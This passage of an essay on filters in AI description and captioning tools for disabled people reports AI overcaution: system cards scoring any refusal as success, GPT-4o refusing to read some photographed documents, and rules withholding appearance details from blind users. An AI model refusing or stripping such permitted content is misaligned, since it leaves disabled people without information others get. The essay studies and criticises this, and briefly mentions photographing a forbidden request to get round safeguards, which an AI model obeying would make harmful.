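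The thesis says that a child who asks about an ancient war should get a simpler, less violent answer than an adult would. The design doesn't provide for this, because the filter checks only the question. If a child asks "What is happening in this painting?", the question would probably pass the filter and the child would get the adult answer. A child who asks "Why are those soldiers killing people?" might get no answer.

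Mistakes about age could affect many adults. If 100 of 1,000 blind visitors were under 18, and a detector were right 90% of the time for both children and adults, it would flag 90 of the children and 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the people whose questions it filtered would then be adults. Ainary gives no error rate for the real detector. The thesis suggests asking people their age when the system can't estimate it, but asking would be simpler and probably more accurate for everyone.

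Even a perfect detector would restrict blind children more than sighted children, who can look at the painting and read its label. A notice at the entrance would let every family decide.

### Harmful pictures that pass as safe

General-purpose safety filters often make the opposite mistake and miss content that demeans disabled people. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-generated images rather than descriptions, but it shows how much filtering depends on who defines harm.

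The researchers worked with disability experts to write two sets of guidelines, one about blind and low-vision people and one about people with dwarfism. Two advocacy organisations helped check them. Each set covers six kinds of harmful picture. Those in the first include unrealistic or mechanical eyes, blindfolds, and white canes held incorrectly. Those in the second include adults drawn as children, fantasy characters, and women with beards.

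Xu and colleagues then gave three image generators 400 prompts for each group, written by members of that group to show how they would like to appear in everyday scenes. Standard detectors had classified all 2,400 resulting pictures as safe, but five disability experts found that 32.2% of the pictures of blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism broke the guidelines.

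The next step was to see whether AI models could find the harmful pictures if they had the guidelines. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of flagged pictures that really were harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful pictures that the model flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds no harmful pictures scores 0.

| Method | Blind and low-vision | Dwarfism |
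|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 with the guidelines | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ShieldGemma2, a safety detector, with the guidelines | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Best general model with the guidelines | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training picture | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Best small model after extra training | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Best model with example pictures or a list of yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.78 |

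Most models did worse than guessing when they had only the written guidelines. Examples and specific questions helped a great deal, but the best scores were still well below the 0.9 or so that detectors reach on ordinary harmful content. The improvement is also less impressive because simply copying the label from the most similar picture came close to the best result for both groups.

Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what counts as harmful. When three of the experts labelled the same 100 pictures, their agreement was 0.97 for dwarfism but only 0.65 for blindness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After that, a single expert labelled each picture. With 600 training examples, the detectors' scores passed 0.8 for dwarfism but barely improved for blindness. More examples won't make the answer clear if experts disagree about whether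 dark glasses are a stereotype.

Communities also change their views about what is inappropriate. Xu and colleagues trained small models on one version of the blindness guidelines and tested them on another version with one kind of harm removed or added. This disrupted detection of the other kinds by averages of about 16% to 29%, depending on the model and the test. A company that trains a model on a community's current views may therefore have to retrain it whenever those views change.

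The researchers had experts label the pictures to spare members of the two communities from looking at hundreds of offensive ones. They acknowledge that this leaves open who should have the authority to change the guidelines and so decide what gets "blocked".

A blind person who generates a picture of themselves for a presentation relies on a description to catch problems, such as the picture showing them in a blindfold. Audo-Sight's ban on describing personal appearance could keep that detail out of the description, so they might use a picture they would otherwise reject.

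### Classifiers that react to the word "blind"

Companies often screen text with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive a passage is. Early evidence cast doubt on whether these classifiers are better than a phrase list at separating insults from ordinary mentions of disability, even though they can use context beyond individual words.

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective, a widely used classifier that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A website that hid everything above 0.4 would have hidden the last two sentences.

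The effect was smaller in ordinary sentences. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with 56 different phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability organisations recommend raised the score by only 0.007 on average, while phrases they advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person", raised it by 0.057. Even recommended phrases produced larger increases for some kinds of disability. Very short sentences probably exaggerate the problem because the classifier has few other words to assess, but image descriptions such as "A blind man with a white cane" can be just as short.

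The cause may lie in the training data. In a large set of online comments used to train such classifiers, people had labelled as toxic 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier trained on these comments can learn to treat any mention of mental illness as a sign of toxicity. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) reports similar results for two other models, which gave very high toxicity scores to the word "autistic". Developers had trained one of the two to be more sensitive to context, but it did no better.

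A newer test found that classifiers also miss real insults. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared toxicity scores from Perspective and from Microsoft Azure's and OpenAI's classifiers with scores from disabled people. The disabled raters gave ableist comments an average of 7.07, while the classifiers gave them 2.46. The two sets of scores were only loosely correlated (0.36 to 0.57).

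Developers can't fix both problems by moving the cut-off. Lowering it catches more insults but also hides more harmless mentions of disability, and raising it does the reverse. These studies tested comments, and companies have updated their classifiers since 2020, so the exact scores no longer matter much. A company that plans to pass its descriptions through a classifier could easily repeat the test with its own sentences first.

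### Developer, creator or reader

Filters go wrong partly because the person who sets them lacks information that somebody else has.

| Who sets the filter | What they know | What they don't know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the system makes mistakes | Who is asking, and why | Audo-Sight removes colours for everyone |
| Creator | Who used a word, and what they meant | What the reader needs | A YouTube channel owner leaves the mask on without ever seeing the captions |
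| Reader | What they need, and what upsets them | What the filter has hidden | A word filter removes a friend's post |

Developers are best placed to deal with errors because they can measure how often their software transcribes a word or reads a sign incorrectly, but they are poorly placed to judge taste. Creators can tell a quotation from an insult, but they might not rely on the captions themselves.

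*CapTune* (Huang, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues, 2025) divides control over captions for non-speech sounds, such as music and thunder, between creators and viewers. The creator first sets the plainest and most elaborate versions they would accept, using one slider for detail and another for expressiveness. The viewer then picks a square within those limits on a grid, and GPT-4o rewrites the captions to match. If the viewer does nothing, the original captions appear.

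Suppose a creator allows levels of detail from 2 to 8 and a viewer chooses 6. The system calculates

(6 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.67

and asks GPT-4o for captions about two-thirds of the way from the plainest version to the most elaborate. One viewer might read "Thunder" where another reads "Rumbling thunder crashes violently". Viewers can also choose, without any limit from the creator, whether captions emphasise the source of a sound, imitate it or describe its qualities.

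The researchers tried the system with seven creators and 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. The creators liked keeping some control. One objected when "Anna exhales" became "Anna exhales with a sigh of relief", because the scene was meant to be ambiguous. Nine of the viewers felt more engaged with the videos, but seven disliked captions that interpreted a sound for them. One questioned whether dolphins were really splashing "full of vitality", and another complained, "The movie is thinking for me". These were single sessions with short clips and no comparison group, so the results are better evidence of what people liked than of how well viewers followed the story.

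CapTune's division of control works because a sound effect has many faithful descriptions, and a creator can reasonably rule out some of them. An audible swear word has only one faithful caption, so the creator has no range to set. The same is true of the placard's wording, although the newspaper may still decide how much to say about the crowd or the building. When content has only one faithful version, the reader has the strongest claim to decide whether to hear it.

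### Defaults, children and shared devices

A filter setting achieves little if most readers never open it. Most of the people Heung and colleagues interviewed had never used word filters, though all had dealt with abuse online. One who did use them said she was "constantly updating" her list with new variations. Most people will therefore get the default, which for descriptions and captions should match what others can see or hear. Someone who wants less can then turn on a filter, knowing that it exists.

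More options don't always give people more control. Seven of CapTune's viewers described adjusting the settings as trial and error, and six found the ten-by-ten grid too dense or hard to use. Nine wanted the system to save their preferences and apply them to every video. Heung and colleagues' participants mostly preferred switches that filter each type of abuse over sliders that set how much of it to remove. One compared "mildly ableist" to being punched mildly in the face. Several thought switches would be easier to use with a screen reader or with limited hand movement.

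Those switches suit comments from strangers better than descriptions. A blind person may want to block sexual remarks about themselves but still have an app describe a nude painting. A description tool would do better to offer separate settings for its own wording, for text it reads aloud and for what it says about pictures.

For children, a parent or teacher can choose a setting on the child's own account, so the system doesn't have to guess ages from voices. The equal-access standard still applies, so a deaf child's captions should hide only what is also hidden from a hearing sibling. Captions can also be simplified without hiding anything. One CapTune participant imagined captions that started at a basic level for deaf children learning English and became more complex as the children grew.

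Shared devices create conflicts that a personal setting can't settle. Two people watching one television may want different captions, but the screen has room for only one version, so to get both, one of them would have to read captions on a phone. If an app reads a description aloud on a bus, other passengers may hear a slur. The user can prevent that with headphones or a braille display, so it isn't a reason to remove the word. On a museum kiosk, a filter that one visitor turns on should switch off when they leave, or the next visitor will get censored answers they didn't choose. The private version of Audo-Sight recognises its registered users by voice. This could carry each person's settings between devices, but it would require storing a voice profile, which some people would rather not provide.

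### Choosing without seeing what is hidden

The hardest problem with reader control is that people have to decide whether to filter content before they know what it is. They may also forget about a filter they turned on months ago. Four of CapTune's viewers couldn't tell "what exactly changed" even right after adjusting their captions themselves.

Heung and colleagues' participants wanted to see what a filter was removing, test it before relying on it, and undo its mistakes. Some wanted to exempt particular friends so that the filter wouldn't remove reclaimed words. Most favoured a warning that left the original one click away. Participants also had practical reasons for not wanting content to vanish, such as the risk that hiding a death threat could spare someone distress but leave them in danger.

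A warning needs enough detail to be useful. Several participants trusted a filter more if it named the type of abuse, because they could then judge whether it had classified the comment correctly. Others found even the category upsetting on a bad day and preferred a general warning. Many admitted that they would nearly always look at the comment anyway, with one estimating about 80% of the time. A couple wanted the filter to remove the option to view the comment so that they wouldn't be tempted.

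An app should warn before reading out a slur only if the reader has asked for warnings, since someone reading a long report on hate crime would soon tire of responding to them. The app can also warn only about slurs it recognises. A reader who turns on a filter for ableist language may still hear an insult that the classifier missed, and developers should make this clear when the reader turns the filter on.

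## How designers have assessed the risks

A developer can't tell users how often a filter misses insults or hides harmless words unless someone has measured it. A useful assessment establishes whom a system harms, how often and how badly, and whether those people can notice the harm. If the system includes a safeguard, such as a blocklist or a refusal, the assessment also has to count the harm it causes.

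### Asking users about harm

Hanuschock and Silverman asked people whether AI mistakes had hurt them. Among users of AI descriptions, 21% of blind and low-vision people said yes, compared with 9% of sighted people. Among users of AI captions, 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing people (13 of 54) said yes, compared with 4% of people without disabilities. The paper gives 15% for hearing people with other disabilities, but its numbers (57 of 473) come to 12%.

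Some of the mistakes were serious. One participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog," and captions gave another the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call AI descriptions mostly accurate (59% to 52%), even though blind users reported harm more than twice as often as sighted users. One likely reason is that people who can't see the original miss some errors. The comparison is rough, because over a third of the disabled users were sighted.

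The harm figures also leave out unnoticed mistakes and don't give a rate per description. One hearing participant wanted developers to test captions on people with different kinds of speech, publish the results, and, if a model worked less well for some speakers, withdraw it until they had retrained it.

### OpenAI's pilot with Be My Eyes

In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the model behind Be My AI and came out a week after Be My Eyes' statement about blurred faces.

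The Be My AI pilot began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They reported hallucinations and basic errors, sometimes delivered with great confidence. One tester got a description of a dish that wasn't on the menu.

OpenAI reports that such errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot, but it gives no error rate for the beginning or the end. With users' permission, it could have checked a random sample of descriptions. If 10% contained an error, an estimate from a sample of 500 would usually have been within three percentage points of the true rate.

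The pilot was more useful for finding out what people wanted. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and those of people they met or came across on social media. OpenAI accepted that sighted people get this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. It said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone.

### Refusals scored as successes

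In separate tests reported in the system card, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that a picture doesn't support, such as what personality type someone has. Each test counted a refusal as a success, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100% on all three.

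OpenAI also scored the style of the refusals and counted only short ones as correct. By that measure, correct refusals rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI's example of a good answer to the personality question was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A reply that described the person's expression and clothes, then explained what the model wouldn't guess, would help a blind user more, but it would probably have been too long to pass the style test.

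Another safeguard extracted the text from each image and scored it for harmful content, so that people couldn't get round the rules by photographing a forbidden request. The model and its safeguards together refused 100% of screenshots of such requests, which met OpenAI's target. The card reports no comparable test on protest signs, letters or medicine labels, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards blocked text that a blind person needed.

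The model's accuracy on race, gender and age was similar across demographic groups. OpenAI still trained it to refuse most questions about those traits, because equal accuracy can lead to unequal harm. The company called the model's refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and left open whether visually impaired users should get "special consideration". Its system card gave no refusal rate for blind people's own questions, but a later diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did.

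### Refusal figures in 2026

Companies now report unnecessary refusals as well as warranted ones. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

This is a clear improvement on scoring every refusal as a success, but an overall rate can hide a problem that affects few users. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests in a test ask the model to read a photographed document, and the model refuses 18% of these, as GPT-4o did with requests to read text in the diary study. If it refuses 1% of everything else, the overall rate is

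0.01 × 18% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.2%

A company could truthfully call refusals rare even though a blind user would have nearly one document in five refused. Reporting the two rates separately would show the difference.

### Harm to the people in the picture

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities have focused on the people a system describes. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, examined systems that label pictures, as Facebook's did. They distinguish four kinds of representational harm: demeaning a group, stereotyping it, erasing it and "reifying" it. Reifying means treating a social category such as gender as a natural fact that anyone can read from a person's appearance.

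They also sort existing tests into five types. The table shows how each could detect erasure.

| What the test examines | Example of erasure |
|---|---|
| Whether particular labels occur | The system has a label for the Bible but none for the Quran or Torah |
| How often labels occur for different groups | It names dishes from richer countries but calls other dishes "food" |
| Accuracy for different groups | It recognises objects better in pictures from richer countries |
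| The effect of changing the picture | It stops recognising a person when the tester adds an assistive device |
| The model's internal workings | It ignores wheelchair users when it labels a group "people" |

All five types of test can also detect the other three harms. So if a company reports only that its system passed a test of accuracy across groups, it hasn't said which harm it was looking for.

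Reducing one harm can increase another. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a suffragist march labelled "people, walking, street". The description is accurate and inoffensive, and it avoids guessing anyone's gender, but it leaves out that the marchers were women and so why they were marching. Which harm matters more depends partly on the use, as Facebook found when it weighed the value of its labels against the risk of mistakes. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media platform might remove labels to avoid demeaning people, while the developers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasure is worse than an occasional wrong label.

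### Counting demeaning words

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, an earlier paper by Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), applied this approach. The team tested VinVL, a leading model at the time, on about 32,000 pictures from two widely used collections, COCO and Conceptual Captions. They recognised that a bad description can harm both the people who read it and the people in the picture, but they measured only harm to the people in the picture.

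In one test, Wang and colleagues counted demeaning words. Because many words have several senses, they made three counts using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The lowest count includes a word only if all its senses are on a list of demeaning terms, the middle count includes it if its most common sense is listed, and the highest includes it if any sense is listed.

| Descriptions with a demeaning word | Lowest count | Middle count | Highest count |
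|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, written by VinVL | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| COCO, written by people | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| Conceptual Captions, written by VinVL | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Conceptual Captions, written by people | 11 | 37 | 662 |

The paper labels both sets of human descriptions "COCO", but the last row must refer to Conceptual Captions. The highest counts are many times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on how the test treats words with more than one meaning. One flagged description mentioned "a crazy clown holding a blank sign", where "clown" may have been accurate.

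VinVL did better than people by every count, though COCO has five human descriptions for each picture, which may explain part of the gap on COCO. Wang and colleagues attribute VinVL's result to its less varied wording. A model that described every photograph as "a person standing outside" would get a perfect score because it would never use a demeaning word, but it would be useless to a blind reader.

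A test for stereotyping, by contrast, flagged too much. It looked for words the picture didn't support and found at least one in 65% of VinVL's descriptions of COCO pictures. Wang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit, partly because WordNet classes "street" as a kind of "road", so a correct description could count as too specific.

Researchers got a more convincing result by looking at what the model VinVL left out of its descriptions. After they allowed for the size and position of objects, VinVL was less likely to mention a tie when the main person in the picture appeared to be a woman. Someone relying on the description would then picture her without the tie that a sighted viewer would see. Counting false or offensive words can't detect this omission, because every word in the description may be true.

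Wang and colleagues warn that using word lists to remove demeaning language can itself erase people. They also point out that a test can't measure how a model describes scenes missing from the test's pictures. A model could pass every test on COCO without having to describe a protest sign that quotes a slur. They recommend that people whom such systems have harmed or could harm help design the tests.

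### A student project's list of risks

Small teams can at least start by listing what might go wrong. *Culturally Aware Alt Text Chrome Extension*, a 2025 student project at the University of Washington, describes a browser tool that explains clothing, food, landmarks and other cultural details in pictures. The students interviewed three people, two blind and one with low vision correctable with glasses. People who already knew a culture wanted shorter descriptions than those who didn't.

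The project identifies four risks: inaccurate or invented content, stereotyping, offensive assumptions, and too much detail. To reduce them, the tool asks its model set questions about the picture before writing the alt text. Users can also enter their cultural identity and choose how much background information they want.

One of the set questions is about the ethnicity of the people in the image, which encourages the model to make the kind of assumption the list warns about. In the students' example, the tool described "an Asian woman" in a Chinese Hanfu dress playing a guzheng, a stringed instrument, in front of the Eiffel Tower. The clothing and instrument are visible, but the model had to infer the woman's ethnicity. The three interviewees were an Indian man and two white American women, so they might not have noticed a mistake about Chinese dress.

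The students audited only the tool's interface. They found that the colours had enough contrast and that VoiceOver announced when the settings had saved, but that the text couldn't be enlarged. These checks matter because blind people can't benefit from settings they can't operate with a screen reader, but they don't show how often any of the four risks occurred. That would have required something like Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's sentence-by-sentence check, or guidelines like those that Xu and colleagues wrote with disability experts.

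### Scores that favour sighted readers

Checking sentences by hand is slow, so developers often use automatic scores. The most common kind compares a generated description with reference descriptions that people wrote for the same picture. BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, counts the short word sequences they share and penalises generated descriptions that are shorter than the references.

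Suppose the reference for the protest photograph is "A woman in a wheelchair holds up a sign". A description with exactly those words gets full marks, but one that also quotes the sign scores lower because the extra words match nothing in the reference. The reference may also be poor. Wang and colleagues found that the human descriptions in COCO and Conceptual Captions contained no proper names and often included phrases such as "picture of", contrary to standard advice on alt text.

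Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, tested whether scores from BLEU and two similar measures, METEOR and ROUGE, match what readers want. They used an existing set of Wikipedia pictures, each paired with articles on different subjects, such as hairstyles and advertising. Blind, low-vision and sighted people had rated descriptions written for each pairing. Kapur and Kreiss scored each description by comparing it with the others for the same picture and article.

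All the scores tracked sighted people's ratings more closely than those of blind and low-vision people. One possible reason is that the blind and low-vision raters strongly preferred longer descriptions, but none of the scores rose significantly with length. Context may be another reason. When Kapur and Kreiss also compared descriptions with ones written for other articles, the scores mostly became a worse guide to blind and low-vision people's ratings, though often a better guide to sighted people's.

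The main comparison used only 68 descriptions, all from Wikipedia, and blind and sighted people's ratings largely agreed. The study therefore doesn't show that a model with a high BLEU score is bad for blind readers. But a company that used BLEU scores to choose between two similar models could easily pick the one that sighted people prefer.

### AI models as judges

Some developers now use a vision-language model to judge the descriptions instead. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such judges on answers to questions blind users would be likely to ask about video clips. They started with good answers and used another model to insert one of 12 kinds of failure into each. A judge could name up to two kinds, so guessing two at random would have been right about 17% of the time.

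The best judge, GPT-5.4, identified the planted failure in 52.6% of cases, and the best open-weight model did so in 24.6%. These figures probably understate how many bad answers the judges would catch, because a judge may have detected a failure but named the wrong kind. However, missing evidence was among the hardest failures for even the strongest judges to identify, which makes them poorly suited to checking what a filter has removed without notice.

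GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer 94.2% of the time. Some of its answers may have been better, but a company that has a model grade its own answers can't easily tell. Zhao and colleagues improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points with a step-by-step checking procedure and tools for extracting visual evidence.

### Which caption errors matter

The usual measure for captions is the word error rate. If a speaker says *N* words, and the software replaces *S* of them, omits *D* and inserts *I* extra ones, the rate is

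(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The woman's sentence, "A driver called me a cripple and drove off", has nine words. A caption that masks "cripple" has an error rate of 1/9, or 11%. So does a caption that omits the "a" before "cripple", although almost any reader could supply the missing word.

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, developed a measure that treats these errors differently. It estimates how hard a missing or mistaken word would be to guess from its neighbours (*U*) and how far the error changes the meaning (*M*). The impact of each error is

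0.65*U* + 0.35*M*

These weights are based on results from an earlier study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people answered questions about faulty captions. A sentence's score depends on its worst error, adjusted for its length and the number of errors.

For an omitted word, *M* is 0.05 for each letter. Suppose the masked slur counts as omitted and has a *U* of 0.9, because a driver could use many different words for a passenger. Its impact is then 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.71. If the missing "a" has a *U* of 0.1, its impact is 0.08. The new measure therefore rates the mask as nearly nine times as bad as the missing "a", while the word error rate is the same for both captions.

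Kafle and Huenerfauth tested the measure with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who rated 45 pairs of captions from "useless" to "useful" on a ten-level scale. The captions in each pair had the same word error rate but different scores on the new measure. Participants preferred the captions that scored better on the new measure, by a median of 2.5 points. Their ratings correlated with the new measure at 0.74 and with the word error rate at only 0.11.

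The gap between those correlations makes the word error rate look weaker than it is. All the captions had rates between 25% and 30%, so the rate could do little to predict which ones people would prefer. The preference within pairs is better evidence because it shows that readers saw a clear difference between captions with equal word error rates.

Participants could also see the correct sentence at the top of the screen, so their ratings show how bad an error looks to someone who knows about it, but a deaf person in a meeting sees only the caption. The measure covers only the reader's interests, so if a caption falsely shows a coworker using a slur, the harm to the coworker doesn't affect the score.

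### One filter, counted for each party

A hypothetical test shows how to keep those interests separate. To assess a blocklist that includes "cripple", a company could have blind testers photograph the newspaper page with the bus protest 100 times, each time asking the app to describe the picture and read the sign. A sighted checker would then compare the answers with the page.

Without the blocklist, the app reads the sign correctly 90 times and misreads it as "Call me a cripple" 10 times. In five of the 90 correct cases, it also calls the woman "a cripple" in its own words. The company then repeats the test with the blocklist masking every use of the word, and again with the blocklist applied only to the app's own words.

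| Out of 100 descriptions | No filter | Blocklist on everything | Blocklist on the app's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: slur missing from a correct reading of the sign | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Reader: hears a false version of the sign | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Woman: her complaint loses its main word | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Woman: the app insults her | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman: the app misquotes her | 10 | 10 | 10 |
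| Company: descriptions containing the slur | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only the company's count of offensive words improves completely under the full blocklist. The blocklist does little for the reader, because it removes a true word from 90 readings and corrects none of the false ones. It spares the woman five insults but weakens her complaint 90 times. The newspaper avoids seeming to insult her on its own page, but most blind readers no longer learn why it chose the photograph.

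Now suppose the company combines safety and accuracy into one score. For safety, it uses the share of descriptions without a slur. For accuracy, it uses the share of the sign's nine words that the app reads correctly. "Call me a cripple" gets three of the nine right, so accuracy without the filter is

(90 × 9 + 10 × 3) / 900 = 93%

The full blocklist removes one correct word from every reading, but accuracy falls only a little, to 82%, because the score gives "cripple" the same weight as "and". The average of safety and accuracy still rises from 47% to 91%, which makes the filter look like a great success.

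The company also has to consider who can notice each problem. Readers can notice a masked word but not a false version of the sign. The woman doesn't hear any of the descriptions, so the company can't rely on her complaints to learn about the insults.

The rate of insults is also uncertain. The test found five in 100 descriptions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even if the test had found none, the rate could still be as high as 3%, so the company needs a much larger sample to measure rare but serious harms.

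If the estimate of five insults is about right, the full blocklist benefits the woman only if one insult harms her more than 18 removals of the word from her complaint. Applying the list only to the app's own words prevents the same five insults and removes nothing from the sign, but its combined score is 47%, the same as with no filter.
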